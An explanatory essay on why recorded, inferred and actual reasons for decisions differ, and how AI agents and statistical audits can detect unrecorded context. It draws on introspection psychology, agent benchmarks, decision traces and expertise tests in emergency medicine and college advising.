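The 97% figure is therefore a prediction about a model that reproduces the ticket statistics exactly and gets no other information. A language model has background knowledge, and its instructions may forbid it to mention calls that aren't on file. Either could prevent the false message. Testing on held-out tickets can't show whether they do, because the approver made those decisions and "as agreed by phone" is true wherever it appears. To find out, a company would have to let the agent make the decisions itself, then check its messages with the sales team.

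## Recorded reasons, inferred reasons and actual reasons

When the approver at the refund desk writes "as agreed by phone", she gives the true reason for the refund. A company could add a reason field to every ticket and train its agent on the entries. This would probably help, but the agent could still mistake a recorded or inferred reason for the actual one. The recorded reason is what the person writes in a field or note, the inferred reason is what a model works out from the person's behavior, and the actual reason is what led the person to make the decision.

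The recorded, inferred and actual reasons for a decision can all differ on one ticket. Suppose refund tickets have a reason field with the options "faulty product", "late delivery" and "goodwill". The approver grants a refund because a salesperson promised it, but the menu has no option for that, so she picks "goodwill". A model given a few thousand of her tickets infers that she favors premium customers. Neither mistake would look odd to someone checking the ticket, because "goodwill" is the closest option and premium status does predict her decisions.

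Asking the person who made the decision for the actual reason should work well if it was a phone call, but people are less reliable about influences they didn't notice.

### How well people know their own reasons

Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is a familiar face, which we can pick out among a thousand without being able to say how. His paper *The Logic of Tacit Inference* explains this with two kinds of awareness. We have focal awareness of what we attend to, such as the face, and only subsidiary awareness of the clues we rely on, such as its features. The clues also look different in isolation than they do as parts of the whole. A loan officer who tries to list what worried her about an applicant may therefore leave out most of it, even if she tries to be honest.

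People can give reasons that had little to do with what they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

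Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people give a reason for a decision, they judge which causes would be plausible, much as an onlooker would, rather than remembering how they decided. For example, people would find a stocking's knit a plausible reason to prefer it, but not its position on a table.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea with the file of a woman applying for a counseling job. They varied five details, including whether the file described her as attractive, mentioned excellent academic credentials, or said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, said how such details would affect their opinion of someone. The table shows correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

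| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were right about intelligence, where cultural standards for what should count are fairly clear, but on the other ratings they made much the same mistakes as people who had read nothing. Each correlation covers only five details, so the figures are rough.

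Agreement between two accounts of a decision is weak evidence that either is right if observers can give the same wrong reasons as the people who decided. For example, the approver may say that she grants refunds to reward loyal customers, and a language model given her tickets may produce the same explanation. The model was also trained on many texts about why companies grant refunds, so both accounts could reflect a common, plausible explanation rather than her actual reason.

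There are good reasons to doubt the most pessimistic reading of these studies. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics who reanalyzed the job-applicant study found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study is the wrong test, because the position of the stockings is a psychological cause of the decision process and not part of it. That argument may defend introspection, but it is less useful to a company, because if an approver is more lenient with the last ticket of the day, her records are affected whether or not the ticket's position is part of her reasoning.

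Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two movies, which differed on nine listed attributes such as size or quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

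Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, who saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so the choosers knew something about their own choices that the observers could not work out. The choosers were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% got the whole method right.

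In these studies, the researchers put every attribute that was supposed to matter on the screen and set its value themselves, so they could treat the weights fitted to the choices as the true ones. The same procedure at the refund desk would give tier a heavy weight. Participants also didn't have to name an influence that was missing from the list, which a company needs its approver to do.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately when an influence is noticeable and a plausible cause of the decision. A salesperson's promise is both, so the approver's account of its influence is probably reliable. Her account is less reliable for subtler influences, such as the tone of a customer's email.

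### When the reason field is wrong

The person who fills in a reason field is sometimes recording someone else's reason. When a customer drops a purchase, for example, the salesperson usually chooses which reason to record. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues built this situation into a test for AI agents in *Era by Eon* (2026). They generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 2,500 deals, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. The agents could read all of these records through simulated business software.

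One customer planned an expansion, an additional purchase on top of its existing contract, and then dropped it. The salesperson chose "Timing revisit next year" from a fixed list of reasons. But on a recorded call, someone from the customer's company said the board had called off the purchase because of an outage. The speaker identified the outage as the one in the customer's last urgent support ticket before the deal closed. An agent that reads only the sales system will answer "timing". To answer correctly, an agent has to find the remark among many calls, recognize that it gives the cause, and look up the ticket in the help desk.

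Another question asks what service credit the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. A service credit is a discount for failing to provide the service that the contract promised. The contract record gives 0%. But on a call on August 22, 2024, the salesperson promised five percentage points for each calendar month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket. The credit would stop at 15% and run from the first such month. She added that the promise was not in the paperwork yet. The agent has to combine her rule with records from two other systems:

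- The contract ran from September 19, 2023 to September 19, 2024.
- The customer opened urgent tickets on December 6, March 1, May 31 and September 18, which fall in four different months.
- Four months at five points each would make 20%, so the cap of 15% applies.
- December 2023 through September 2024 is 10 months.

The correct answer is a 15% credit for 10 months, starting in December 2023. This case is similar to the promises at the refund desk, but here somebody recorded the call.

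Gruenbaum and colleagues wrote eight questions of this general kind. They tested 12 agents by running six language models in each of two programs, one of which let the model write and run code. Each agent tried every question three times, and an answer counted only if all its parts were correct.

| What the agent had to find out | Correct attempts out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Who had left a customer's company, and when | 21 |
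| Why a customer dropped an expansion | 13 |
| What a salesperson's deals are worth today, by rules implied in an old report | 12 |
| What service credit the company owes | 10 |
| Which planned feature a lost deal was waiting for | 10 |
| Which of two conflicting amounts the sales forecast uses | 7 |
| Which renewal offer a customer signed | 1 |
| Which engineer has the most open work on the current roadmap | 0 |

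The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 without code, got 18 of its 24 attempts right. All six of its failures were on the last two questions in the table, where the agents together got 1 of 72 attempts right. (The paper's abstract gives 84 attempts, but 12 agents trying two questions three times each makes 72.) That one success may have been luck, because it came from GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model that got nothing else right in 48 attempts.

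No one on a call states the answer to either question. For the roadmap question, the agent had to notice that an old project had stopped changing and that the team had moved to a new one. For the renewal question, it had to work out which of the customer's three offers was still valid on the day the customer signed. Choosing among the offers at random would have given about 12 correct answers in 36, far more than the agents managed. The result files don't include the agents' answers, so it is impossible to tell whether something steered them toward the wrong offers or they never found the right one.

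The four strongest agents also searched least on these two questions, averaging 7 to 17 tool calls compared with 17 to 109 on the other six. They never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think this fits an agent that reads the record named in the question, finds a plausible value and stops.

Running code helped GPT-6 Astra with ordinary questions but not with hidden facts. On 27 ordinary questions, where the question or a company document stated every rule, it went from 8 correct answers to 24 when it could run code. On the hidden facts, it went from 13 correct attempts to 12. A script can read thousands of records quickly, but the agent still has to know which ones the company relies on.

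The data is synthetic and comes from a single generated company, and the researchers haven't measured how well people would do. Some of the clues are also artificial. The telling remark is always the last thing said on the call, and nothing earlier leads up to it. The test is easier than the refund desk in one important way, because the evidence was always in some system, and an agent with enough access and time could have answered every question. If the reason had been given only in an unrecorded phone call, the right answer would be "I don't know", which this benchmark counts as wrong.

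The customer's remark about the outage is only a recorded reason. In the benchmark, the outage is the true cause because the designers chose it. A real customer might blame an outage to get a better price next year, even though the actual reason was a budget cut.

### Inferring experts' reasons from what they do

When nobody has recorded a reason, a model can still look for patterns in people's behavior. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations based on such patterns could be more useful than the experts' own.

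Cho and colleagues used transcripts of math lessons with children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt contains the last four turns before a tutor's reply and ends with the child's mistake. The dataset includes the original novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert said they would have given. For the experts' own account of their methods, Cho and colleagues used a framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. It has three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy.

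To get the model's account, they gave GPT-4o 320 excerpts with both replies and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. The resulting guide had eight steps. They also had the model write two other guides, one without any excerpts and one from the excerpts but limited to three steps, like the experts' framework.

The main test used five groups of 85 to 99 people with no experience of tutoring math. Each person wrote replies to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average scores fell short of the experts'.

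| Guidance given to novices | Gap to experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Model's guide, written without excerpts | 0.48 |
| Model's guide, written from excerpts, three steps | 0.46 |
| Experts' own framework | 0.43 |
| Model's guide, written from excerpts, any number of steps | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide reduced the gap by 0.52 points more than the experts' framework did. When GPT-4o rather than novices wrote the replies, the guide's advantage was 0.25 points, on a score that also included how human the reply sounded. GPT-4o was judging its own replies, which is an obvious weakness, but a different model's scores gave similar results. GPT-4o's ranking of replies also correlated fairly well (0.71) with that of eight experienced tutors.

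Most of the novices' improvement was in caring, where the guide scored 0.82 points higher than the experts' framework. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. In the guide's second step, the tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort, which anyone can do. In the experts' framework, encouragement is one of many options on a list. The guide may have scored higher partly because it was easier to follow. Cho and colleagues also tried two sets of general tips on correcting students, from the websites of two colleges. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, these tips scored about as well overall as the guide, though the guide did better on usefulness.

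A guide can also be useful without describing what the experts were thinking. "Acknowledge the student's effort," for example, might be good advice even if the experts weren't thinking of it. GPT-4o's replies written with the guide scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own, so the scores measured how good the tutoring was, not how closely it matched the experts' reasoning.

For work records, the most important limitation is that these experts had not taught the lessons. They read the same four turns as the model and said how they would have replied, so whatever guided them was either on the page or part of their general know-how. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can turn know-how about visible material into practical advice, but not that it can recover something an expert knew that wasn't in the transcript, such as that a child had been ill all week.

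Cho and colleagues also had to leave out excerpts that lacked context. Of the 280 set aside for testing, they used only the 122 in which the four turns made the original math problem clear. Real work records aren't filtered this way. Applied to the refund tickets, the same method would probably produce a clear, well-organized guide to favoring premium customers.

### Decision traces and context graphs

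A company can avoid some of this guesswork by keeping decision traces, which record the inputs, rules, exceptions and reasons behind a decision at the time people make it. The idea attracted a lot of attention in December 2025, when Garg set out the view of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital in *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*.

Garg distinguishes rules, which specify what should happen in general, from decision traces, which record what happened in a specific case. Companies keep the rules and the outcomes, but the reasoning that connects them stays in chat threads, calls and people's heads. For example, when a vice president approves a discount on a Zoom call, the sales record shows only the final price. The article calls a connected collection of decision traces a context graph. It would link decisions to the customers, tickets, policies and approvers involved, so that people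 and agents could search for precedents.

In Garg's main example, an agent proposes a 20% discount for a customer renewing a contract. Company policy allows 10% unless someone approves an exception for poor service. The agent finds three serious outages, an open complaint in which the customer threatens to cancel, and a similar exception from the previous quarter. It sends the case to the finance department, which approves the discount. Without a trace of the decision, the sales system shows only "20% discount".

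Talisman's *Context Graphs and Process Knowledge* gives a similar example from maintenance, where a technician changes a step in a procedure and the justification exists only in the technician's head. The technician would have to supply that justification for a trace to include it, whereas software could assemble most of the discount case by itself.

The article is an investor's case for new companies. Garg argues that startups whose software runs the agents can see the whole context of a decision, while established sales systems mainly store the current state of each deal and data warehouses receive their data too late. That may well be true, but the article doesn't test whether agents make better decisions when they have access to traces.

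The discount example also shows how a trace can mislead. It contains what the agent gathered and the fact that finance approved. It doesn't necessarily contain what persuaded finance. Suppose the finance manager approved because she had heard from a colleague that the customer was about to place a much larger order. The trace would still list the outages, and an agent that treated it as a precedent would offer 20% to other customers who had suffered three outages. Asking the manager to type a reason would help if she mentioned the order. But recording a reason immediately protects mainly against forgetting. In Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people gave mistaken reasons within minutes or even seconds of deciding. (Whether an agent's own account of its reasons is reliable is a separate question.)

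The research firm Forrester responded in April 2026 that companies have been building parts of such a graph for decades. Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, already extracts motivations and decisions from Jira records. The incident-analysis tool Jeli organizes what people tried during an outage, who escalated to whom, and the reasoning behind the response. In Forrester's view, decision traces exist but are fragmented. If so, established companies with good records of their systems and customers may have the advantage over startups.

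Forrester's more serious objection is that reasons go out of date, just as companies' inventories of software and equipment do. Someone has to decide which traces still apply, or agents will learn from stale precedents. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with a reversed priority scale, outdated experience left agents worse off than no experience.

Forrester also points out that many important decisions, including pricing exceptions and credit overrides, happen in phone calls and hallway conversations. Decision traces are most effective where work is already digital, as in software development. To capture the rest, a company might have to transcribe every call, and its staff may well object.

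### Why people don't write reasons down

Engineers have tried for decades to record the reasons for their decisions, a practice known as design rationale. One result is the architecture decision record, a document that explains an important choice about a company's software or other technology. People who study design rationale have long pointed out that reasons are hard to collect because one person writes them down and someone else benefits. Stopping to explain a decision also interrupts the work. At the refund desk, the approver already knows about the promise, so she gains nothing from writing it down.

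The benefit of having staff fill in a field doesn't rise smoothly with the number of entries. Suppose the tickets get a box for promises, which the approver should tick before she decides. She never ticks it by mistake, but she forgets it for half of the promised requests in each tier. The most accurate agent then approves the ticked requests and refuses the rest. It is right 82.5% of the time, both before and after the promises move to standard customers.

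If she ticks the box for only a fifth of the promised requests, a premium request without a tick still has a 55% chance of having been promised, so the most accurate agent goes back to approving every premium request. It is right 76% of the time before the promises move and 31% of the time afterward. Until she ticks the box for about a third of promises, the agent still relies mainly on tier, even though the company now has a field for the real reason.

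Ticking a single box takes much less effort than writing an explanation, so the box is more likely to stay above that level. The company has to know about the promises before it can add the box, though. A free-text field could reveal a reason nobody had thought of, but busy staff are more likely to leave it blank or write "approved as discussed".

### Agents that interview staff

An agent could ask people what they know instead of waiting for them to write it down. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes 864 simulations of this. In each one, a language-model agent had to describe a data table by questioning the employees of an invented company, who were also played by language models. The company had 20, 75 or 200 employees. At first, one employee knew everything about the table. The simulation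 then used a model of how diseases spread to pass pieces of that knowledge through the company along formal and informal connections.

The agent started with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it updated its description of the table, scored and criticized the new version, and decided whether to keep questioning the same person. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent moved that colleague to the front of its queue.

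In 820 of the 864 runs (94.9%), the final description mentioned every column of the table. Zuin and colleagues call this "full-knowledge recall", but the term overstates the result, because the agent knew the column names from the start. A language model that compared the descriptions with the originals rated them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness and 2.65 for coherence. The agent slightly overrated its own descriptions, giving them an average of 7.4 out of 10, compared with 6.7 when it could see the originals.

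The agent didn't need to reach the one employee who knew everything. It reached that employee in only 14% of runs in companies with 200 staff, and across the simulations, whether it did had almost no relationship to how faithful its descriptions were. This is encouraging for shared office knowledge, such as knowing that salespeople make promises by phone or that a prefix in a comment has a special meaning. Several people are likely to know such things, and any of them could tell the agent.

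The reason for a particular decision is different because often only one or two people know it. The simulated employees also had their knowledge written into their instructions, so the simulation left out faulty memory and concealed favors. Zuin and colleagues report that they are trying the agent with real employees at their company, Kunumi, and that early results suggest better documentation. That work also concerns knowledge that people can state, not influences on their decisions that they may have missed.

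The psychology suggests that an agent should ask the approver about events she can remember, such as "Did anyone contact you about this request?" Asking "Why did you approve it?" leaves more room for a plausible story. The agent should also avoid telling her its own theory. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people solved a puzzle after seeing a helpful hint. Those who had also seen a useless hint beforehand all credited the useless hint and denied that the helpful one had played any part. Similarly, an approver who is told that she seems to favor premium customers might find the idea convincing and agree even if it is wrong, and the agent would then record its own mistake as her reason.

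## Testing whether human decisions used unrecorded information

Interviews reveal only what staff remember and are willing to mention. A company can also look for unrecorded context in the decisions themselves by comparing cases with the same recorded features and checking whether the human's decision still predicts something about them.

Suppose an auditor at the refund desk later asks the sales team which requests, approved or refused, came with a promise. Among premium customers, the auditor would find that 97% of approved requests and 7% of refused ones came with a promise. If the approver had decided at random within each tier, both figures would be 60%.

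The audit can distinguish the approver who follows promises from the one who favors premium customers because it adds a fact about each request that their statistically identical tickets lack. The auditor in this example knew to ask about promises, but an auditor who doesn't know what to ask can instead use an outcome that partly reflects the hidden information, such as whether a patient turned out to be seriously ill.

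### Swapping decisions between matched cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this idea into a statistical test. X stands for the recorded features of a case, Ŷ for the human's judgment and Y for what later turned out to be true. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

In words, once X is known, the human's judgment gives no further information about Y. The test has five steps:

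1. Form pairs of cases whose recorded features are identical or as close as possible.
2. Count the human's errors in the paired cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human judgments and leave the features and outcomes where they are.
4. Count the errors again. Repeat the tossing and counting many times, say 1,000, always starting from the original data.
5. Find the share of these swapped datasets that have fewer errors than the original, breaking ties at random. This share is approximately the p-value.

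If two cases look identical on record and the human knew nothing more about them, each judgment could equally well have been made about the other case. The original data should then look like any version in which the judgments in such pairs are swapped. If it has fewer errors than almost all of the swapped versions, the human probably had some other way of telling the cases apart.

With yes-or-no decisions, a swap changes the number of errors only when the two cases differ in both decision and outcome. In about 43 of every 100 random pairs of premium refund requests, the approver granted the request with a promise and refused the one without, so a swap would add errors. She did the reverse in about one pair in 800. At the desk where the approver ignores promises, each kind would make up about 12 of every 100 pairs. Twenty premium pairs from the first desk would usually give a p-value below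 1%.

The test can detect that a person used unrecorded information even if the person is less accurate than an algorithm. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues gave an expert a clue missing from the recorded features but had the expert use it only crudely. The expert's average squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, yet the test detected the clue in 94% of runs. When they added the clue to the recorded features, the test wrongly detected unrecorded information in only 3% of runs.

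Imperfect matches are a bigger danger. If the test rejects H₀ whenever the p-value is below α, the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1)

where L is the number of pairs and K the number of swapped datasets. The term ε is zero for identical pairs. Otherwise, it measures how far the worst-matched pair is from a fair coin toss, in the sense that one arrangement of its two judgments was likelier than the other from the start. With 100 pairs, an ε of only 0.001 raises the limit from about 5% to about 15%.

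This is a worst case, but poor matches can ruin the test in practice. In another simulation, the human had no private information and there were 500 cases with three continuous features. When the researchers forced every case into a pair, the test wrongly detected private information every time. Similarly, suppose salespeople promise small refunds more often and approvers also grant them more readily. Pairing a $20 request with a $2,000 one could then suggest that approvers had private knowledge, even though the amount is on the ticket.

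### Emergency-room admissions

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure, combines nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. The researchers used those nine as X and the doctors' decision whether to admit each patient as Ŷ. They set Y to 1 if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home but was readmitted within 30 days.

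The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. If each admission counts as a prediction of a bad outcome, the doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have missed over a quarter of the patients who needed admission, compared with about 1% for the doctors.

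| Pairs of patients | Pairs in which a swap changes the number of errors | Of these, pairs the doctors got right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

The first row is small enough to check by hand, because only six of the 100 pairs matter. The doctors got five of those six the right way round. Guessing by coin toss would get all six right 1 time in 64 and tie the doctors with five right 6 times in 64. Counting half the ties gives 4 in 64, or about 6%.

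The row with 1,000 pairs is the most convincing. Every pair in it matches exactly, while 265 pairs in the last row do not, and the doctors were right in 42 of the 44 pairs that matter. They evidently knew something relevant that the nine characteristics don't capture, though it may have been recorded elsewhere in the hospital's systems. For example, blood thinners make bleeding worse and the score ignores them, but a patient's electronic record may list them. To learn what an AI agent would be missing, a company should include in X everything the agent will see.

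The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. At these hospitals, the emergency doctor decided whether to admit a patient, and usually a specialist decided later whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure. That separation makes the assumption more plausible, but admission may still affect the outcome, since patients have to be in the hospital to get the procedure there.

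### When few cases are identical

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) grouped 2,893 of the same patients by whether they matched on all nine characteristics. This produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Such small groups are enough to show that doctors add information on average, but not to identify the patients for whom their opinion matters most.

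One remedy is to compare patients with the same risk score. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most score levels. But this shows only that the doctors know something the score leaves out, which a better algorithm might extract from the same nine characteristics.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a compromise for data such as X-rays, where exact matches hardly ever occur. They choose a class of prediction models, then find groups of cases within which no model in the class predicts the outcome much better than chance. For every model f in the class and every group S,

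|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is now a small tolerance. If human judgments still go with outcomes inside a group, the humans are adding something those models could not. In a task of diagnosing collapsed lungs, this happened in groups that made up nearly 30% of patients.

This method suits tickets better than exact matching does, because two customers rarely describe a problem in the same words. The human's input can also be free text, such as an approver's note. But the method supports a weaker conclusion, because the human may have noticed something in the X-ray or ticket that the chosen models are too simple to learn.

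### When the decision changes the outcome

Testing actions is harder than testing predictions because an action can affect the outcome used to test it. Suppose the refund auditor can't find out about promises and uses customer complaints instead. Refused customers will complain more than approved customers with identical tickets, even if the approver decides by coin toss. The test would come out positive even though the approver had no private knowledge. Promises avoid this problem because salespeople make them before the decision.

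A company also sees only what followed the option it chose. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies an observer who compares a decision-maker with an adviser but sees only the results of the decision-maker's choices. If both simply recommend what they think best, the observer can't tell from the record whether following the adviser would have gone better. A company that logs an agent's suggestions beside an approver's decisions is in this position.

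Some scoring rules can identify the better-informed of two decision-makers if both choose at the same time and each tries to win the comparison. But Babichenko proves that, with two options, no such rule can secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions. An approver who knows that her score will determine whether an agent replaces her may start making decisions to raise her score.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) defines what it would mean for an action to show expertise. The setting is college advising, and in one example a student has a medical condition that makes it hard to walk long distances. An advisor who learns this in conversation plans a schedule with classrooms close together, and the student gets good grades.

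Let A = 1 if the advisor takes the action and Y = 1 if the outcome is good. X again stands for the recorded features, and U is a hidden fact that is either present or absent. For a student with U = u, the action is expertly targeted if it meets three conditions:

1. It is effective, meaning it improves this student's chances: P(Y=1 | do(A=1), X, U=u) > P(Y=1 | do(A=0), X, U=u).
2. It is targeted, meaning the hidden fact made the advisor more likely to take it: P(A=1 | do(U=u), X) > P(A=1 | do(U=1−u), X).
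3. Its effect is heterogeneous, meaning the improvement in the first condition is larger when U = u than when U = 1−u.

The compact schedule meets all three criteria if it helped the student, if the advisor suggested it because of the student's condition, and if it would have been less helpful to a student without that condition.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of X, A and Y alone can't establish whether decisions used unrecorded information. They construct two worlds that produce the same records, but only one contains expertise. An illustration with convenient numbers has two colleges of 800 students each. At the first, 400 students have a hidden need. The advisor recognizes it and advises all 400, who all do well. She also advises 200 of the others, without any such insight, and 100 of them do well. At the second college, there is no hidden need. The advisor picks 600 students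 at random, and the advice works for 500 of them. Nobody at either college does well without advice.

Both advisors' records show 500 students who got advice and did well, 100 who got advice and did badly, and 200 who got no advice and did badly. The first advisor's work with the needy students meets all three conditions, while the second advisor's work is effective but not targeted. Records of more students wouldn't help distinguish the two advisors, because the proportions would stay the same.

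The swap test is still useful for ruling out expert targeting. If A and Y are independent given X, the action isn't expertly targeted, unless opposing effects happen to cancel exactly, which is unlikely. If they are dependent, the action changes some students' outcomes, hidden information influences the advisor, or both.

### College advising

Schechtman and colleagues applied an adapted version of the test to a trial at Georgia State University with 1,037 students who entered in 2016. For 520 of them, specially trained advisors used a system that flagged students at risk. Five advisors held 5,269 meetings with this group. After each meeting, they ticked the interventions they had used on a list of 20, mostly kinds of advice, and they wrote 1,888 optional comments in total. After four years, the group's grades averaged 0.16 points higher than those of students with ordinary advising. This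 shows that the program helped, but not whether the advisors' private knowledge contributed.

After removing students with missing data, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They matched students on information from enrollment, such as school grades, test scores and expected family contribution. No two students matched exactly, so the researchers used close pairs, with 800 pairs for grades and 700 for re-enrollment. They looked for associations in both directions, because advisors may give helpful advice mainly to students who are already in trouble.

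Five interventions passed. The p-values in the table include a correction for running 40 tests on each outcome.

| Advice | What it went with | p-value | Comments that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review a degree plan | Term grades of 3.5 or higher | 0.040 | 6 |
| Schedule an appointment | Term grades below 3.5 | 0.040 | 157 |
| Correct the course schedule | Term grades below 3.5 | 0.050 | 36 |
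| Deal with problems in degree progress | Term grades below 3.5 | 0.050 | 27 |
| Follow a recommended schedule | Enrolling again the next term | 0.040 | 243 |

These results are fairly fragile. The two p-values of 0.050 fall just under the cutoff before rounding. When the researchers left out students of an advisor who had filled in the checklist inconsistently, the p-value for recommended schedules rose to 0.16. They describe the results as unchanged, but this is true only of the four associations with grades. The most robust result was for advice to schedule an appointment, which was associated with lower grades in every version of the semester test. None of the interventions in students' first year passed the test when the outcome was graduation or enrollment after four years.

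The choice of X is a more serious problem. The researchers matched students on enrollment data and semester, but not on their college grades so far, which the university had on record. An advisor who warned everyone who had poor grades last term would probably produce the same association between warnings and low grades this term, even with no private information.

The five types of intervention that passed the test accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions that advisors logged, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds were potentially expertly targeted. This figure includes routine uses of those five types, so it is better read as the share of interventions that might involve expertise.

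### What the advisors' comments added

The comments helped explain why each intervention passed. In 157 comments, advisors gave a reason for asking a student to schedule an appointment, and in 109 of those they mentioned low engagement, such as a missed meeting. This makes it more likely that the advice went to struggling students than that it harmed them. Advisors usually suggested schedule corrections because a student's course load was too heavy or too light, or a particular course was a problem. One advisor agreed that a student could drop a math course and take it in the summer. Another pressed a student who wanted a break from math to take it anyway to stay on track.

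In the comments, all 243 reasons given for recommending a schedule were that the student had asked. Students who ask about next term's classes probably already plan to return, so the link between recommended schedules and re-enrollment is weak evidence of the advisors' skill. Advisors tailored at least 81 of the schedules, for example to a student's difficulties in a particular class, but the checklist recorded every recommended schedule as the same action.

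Degree planning had the clearest positive association with grades, but only six comments explained why an advisor had done it, so its result remains largely unexplained. The researchers also read comments on three interventions that had not passed. For two of them, the reasons were mostly registration holds, caused by an unpaid balance for example, which administrative data might have predicted.

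The comments, like any recorded reasons, may not match the advisors' actual reasons. They were also optional, and one researcher coded them. Still, they are specific enough to make it plausible that advisors used information from conversations. The statistical test alone could not show that they did.

### Reading the result

A positive result can mean several things:

- The human had useful private knowledge, as the refund approver does about promises.
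- The decision changed the outcome, as when a refusal leads to a complaint.
- Something else prompted the decision and also predicts the outcome, as when students who plan to return ask for a schedule. Schechtman and colleagues call this nuisance confounding.
- The pairs were poor matches, or X left out information that was on record.

Whether a fact is private knowledge or a nuisance is partly a matter of judgment, since noticing that a student wants help can take skill. The distinction matters for crediting advisors, but for an agent trained to copy them, the student's request is unrecorded context either way, unless the training data includes it.

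A negative result is also ambiguous:

- The human may have had no private information, or none related to the chosen outcome. An auditor who checked whether returned products were faulty would learn nothing about promises.
- There may be too few informative pairs. The advisors logged only two referrals to disability services, and no swap involving them could have changed the result. Yet such a referral very likely depends on something the student said.
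- The records may be too noisy. One advisor only ever ticked 10 of the 20 interventions, even when the comments described others.
- Opposing effects may nearly cancel. If advisors help struggling students just enough to bring their grades up to everyone else's, the advice will seem unrelated to grades.

Even when an approver has real private knowledge, it may not be worth consulting her on every case. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) points out that such knowledge has value for a decision only if it can change the best action. At the refund desk, hearing that the approver would refuse a premium request lowers the chance that a promise was made from 60% to 7%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an agent should then refuse instead of approving, and her opinion raises its accuracy on premium requests from 60% to 95%. But if breaking a promise is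 19 times as bad as granting an unnecessary refund, the agent should approve whenever the chance of a promise exceeds 5%, so it would approve every premium request whatever she said.

Shah and colleagues found the same effect with five radiologists reading chest X-rays for five conditions. The readings improved a model's predictions considerably. When the best policy was to act if disease was more likely than not, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to be more useful for the decision. But when the threshold for acting was a five-in-six probability of disease, the readings never changed the best action for 18 of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs.

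### What a company would need

To run the test on its tickets, a company needs four kinds of data:

- The recorded features of each case as they stood just before the decision, including everything the agent will see.
- Decisions that people made without seeing an agent's suggestion.
- A later fact or outcome that the decision could not have changed, known for refused requests as well as approved ones. (If it is known only for approved requests, the company has a selective-labels problem.)
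- Enough closely matched pairs in which the decisions differ.

The person who checks whether a promise was made should not know how the approver decided. The phrase "as agreed by phone" is not useful evidence of a promise, because the approver writes it only after granting a request.

The number of tickets needed depends on how often a pair is informative. In simulations by Alur and colleagues where every pair was informative, 25 pairs gave about an 80% chance of detecting a human who was right 75% of the time. Detecting one who was right 60% of the time took 150 pairs. In the emergency-room data, only 44 of 1,000 identical pairs were informative. At that rate, a company would need about 3,400 pairs to get 150 informative ones. The refund desk needs far fewer because the approver grants and refuses many premium requests and nearly always follows the promise.

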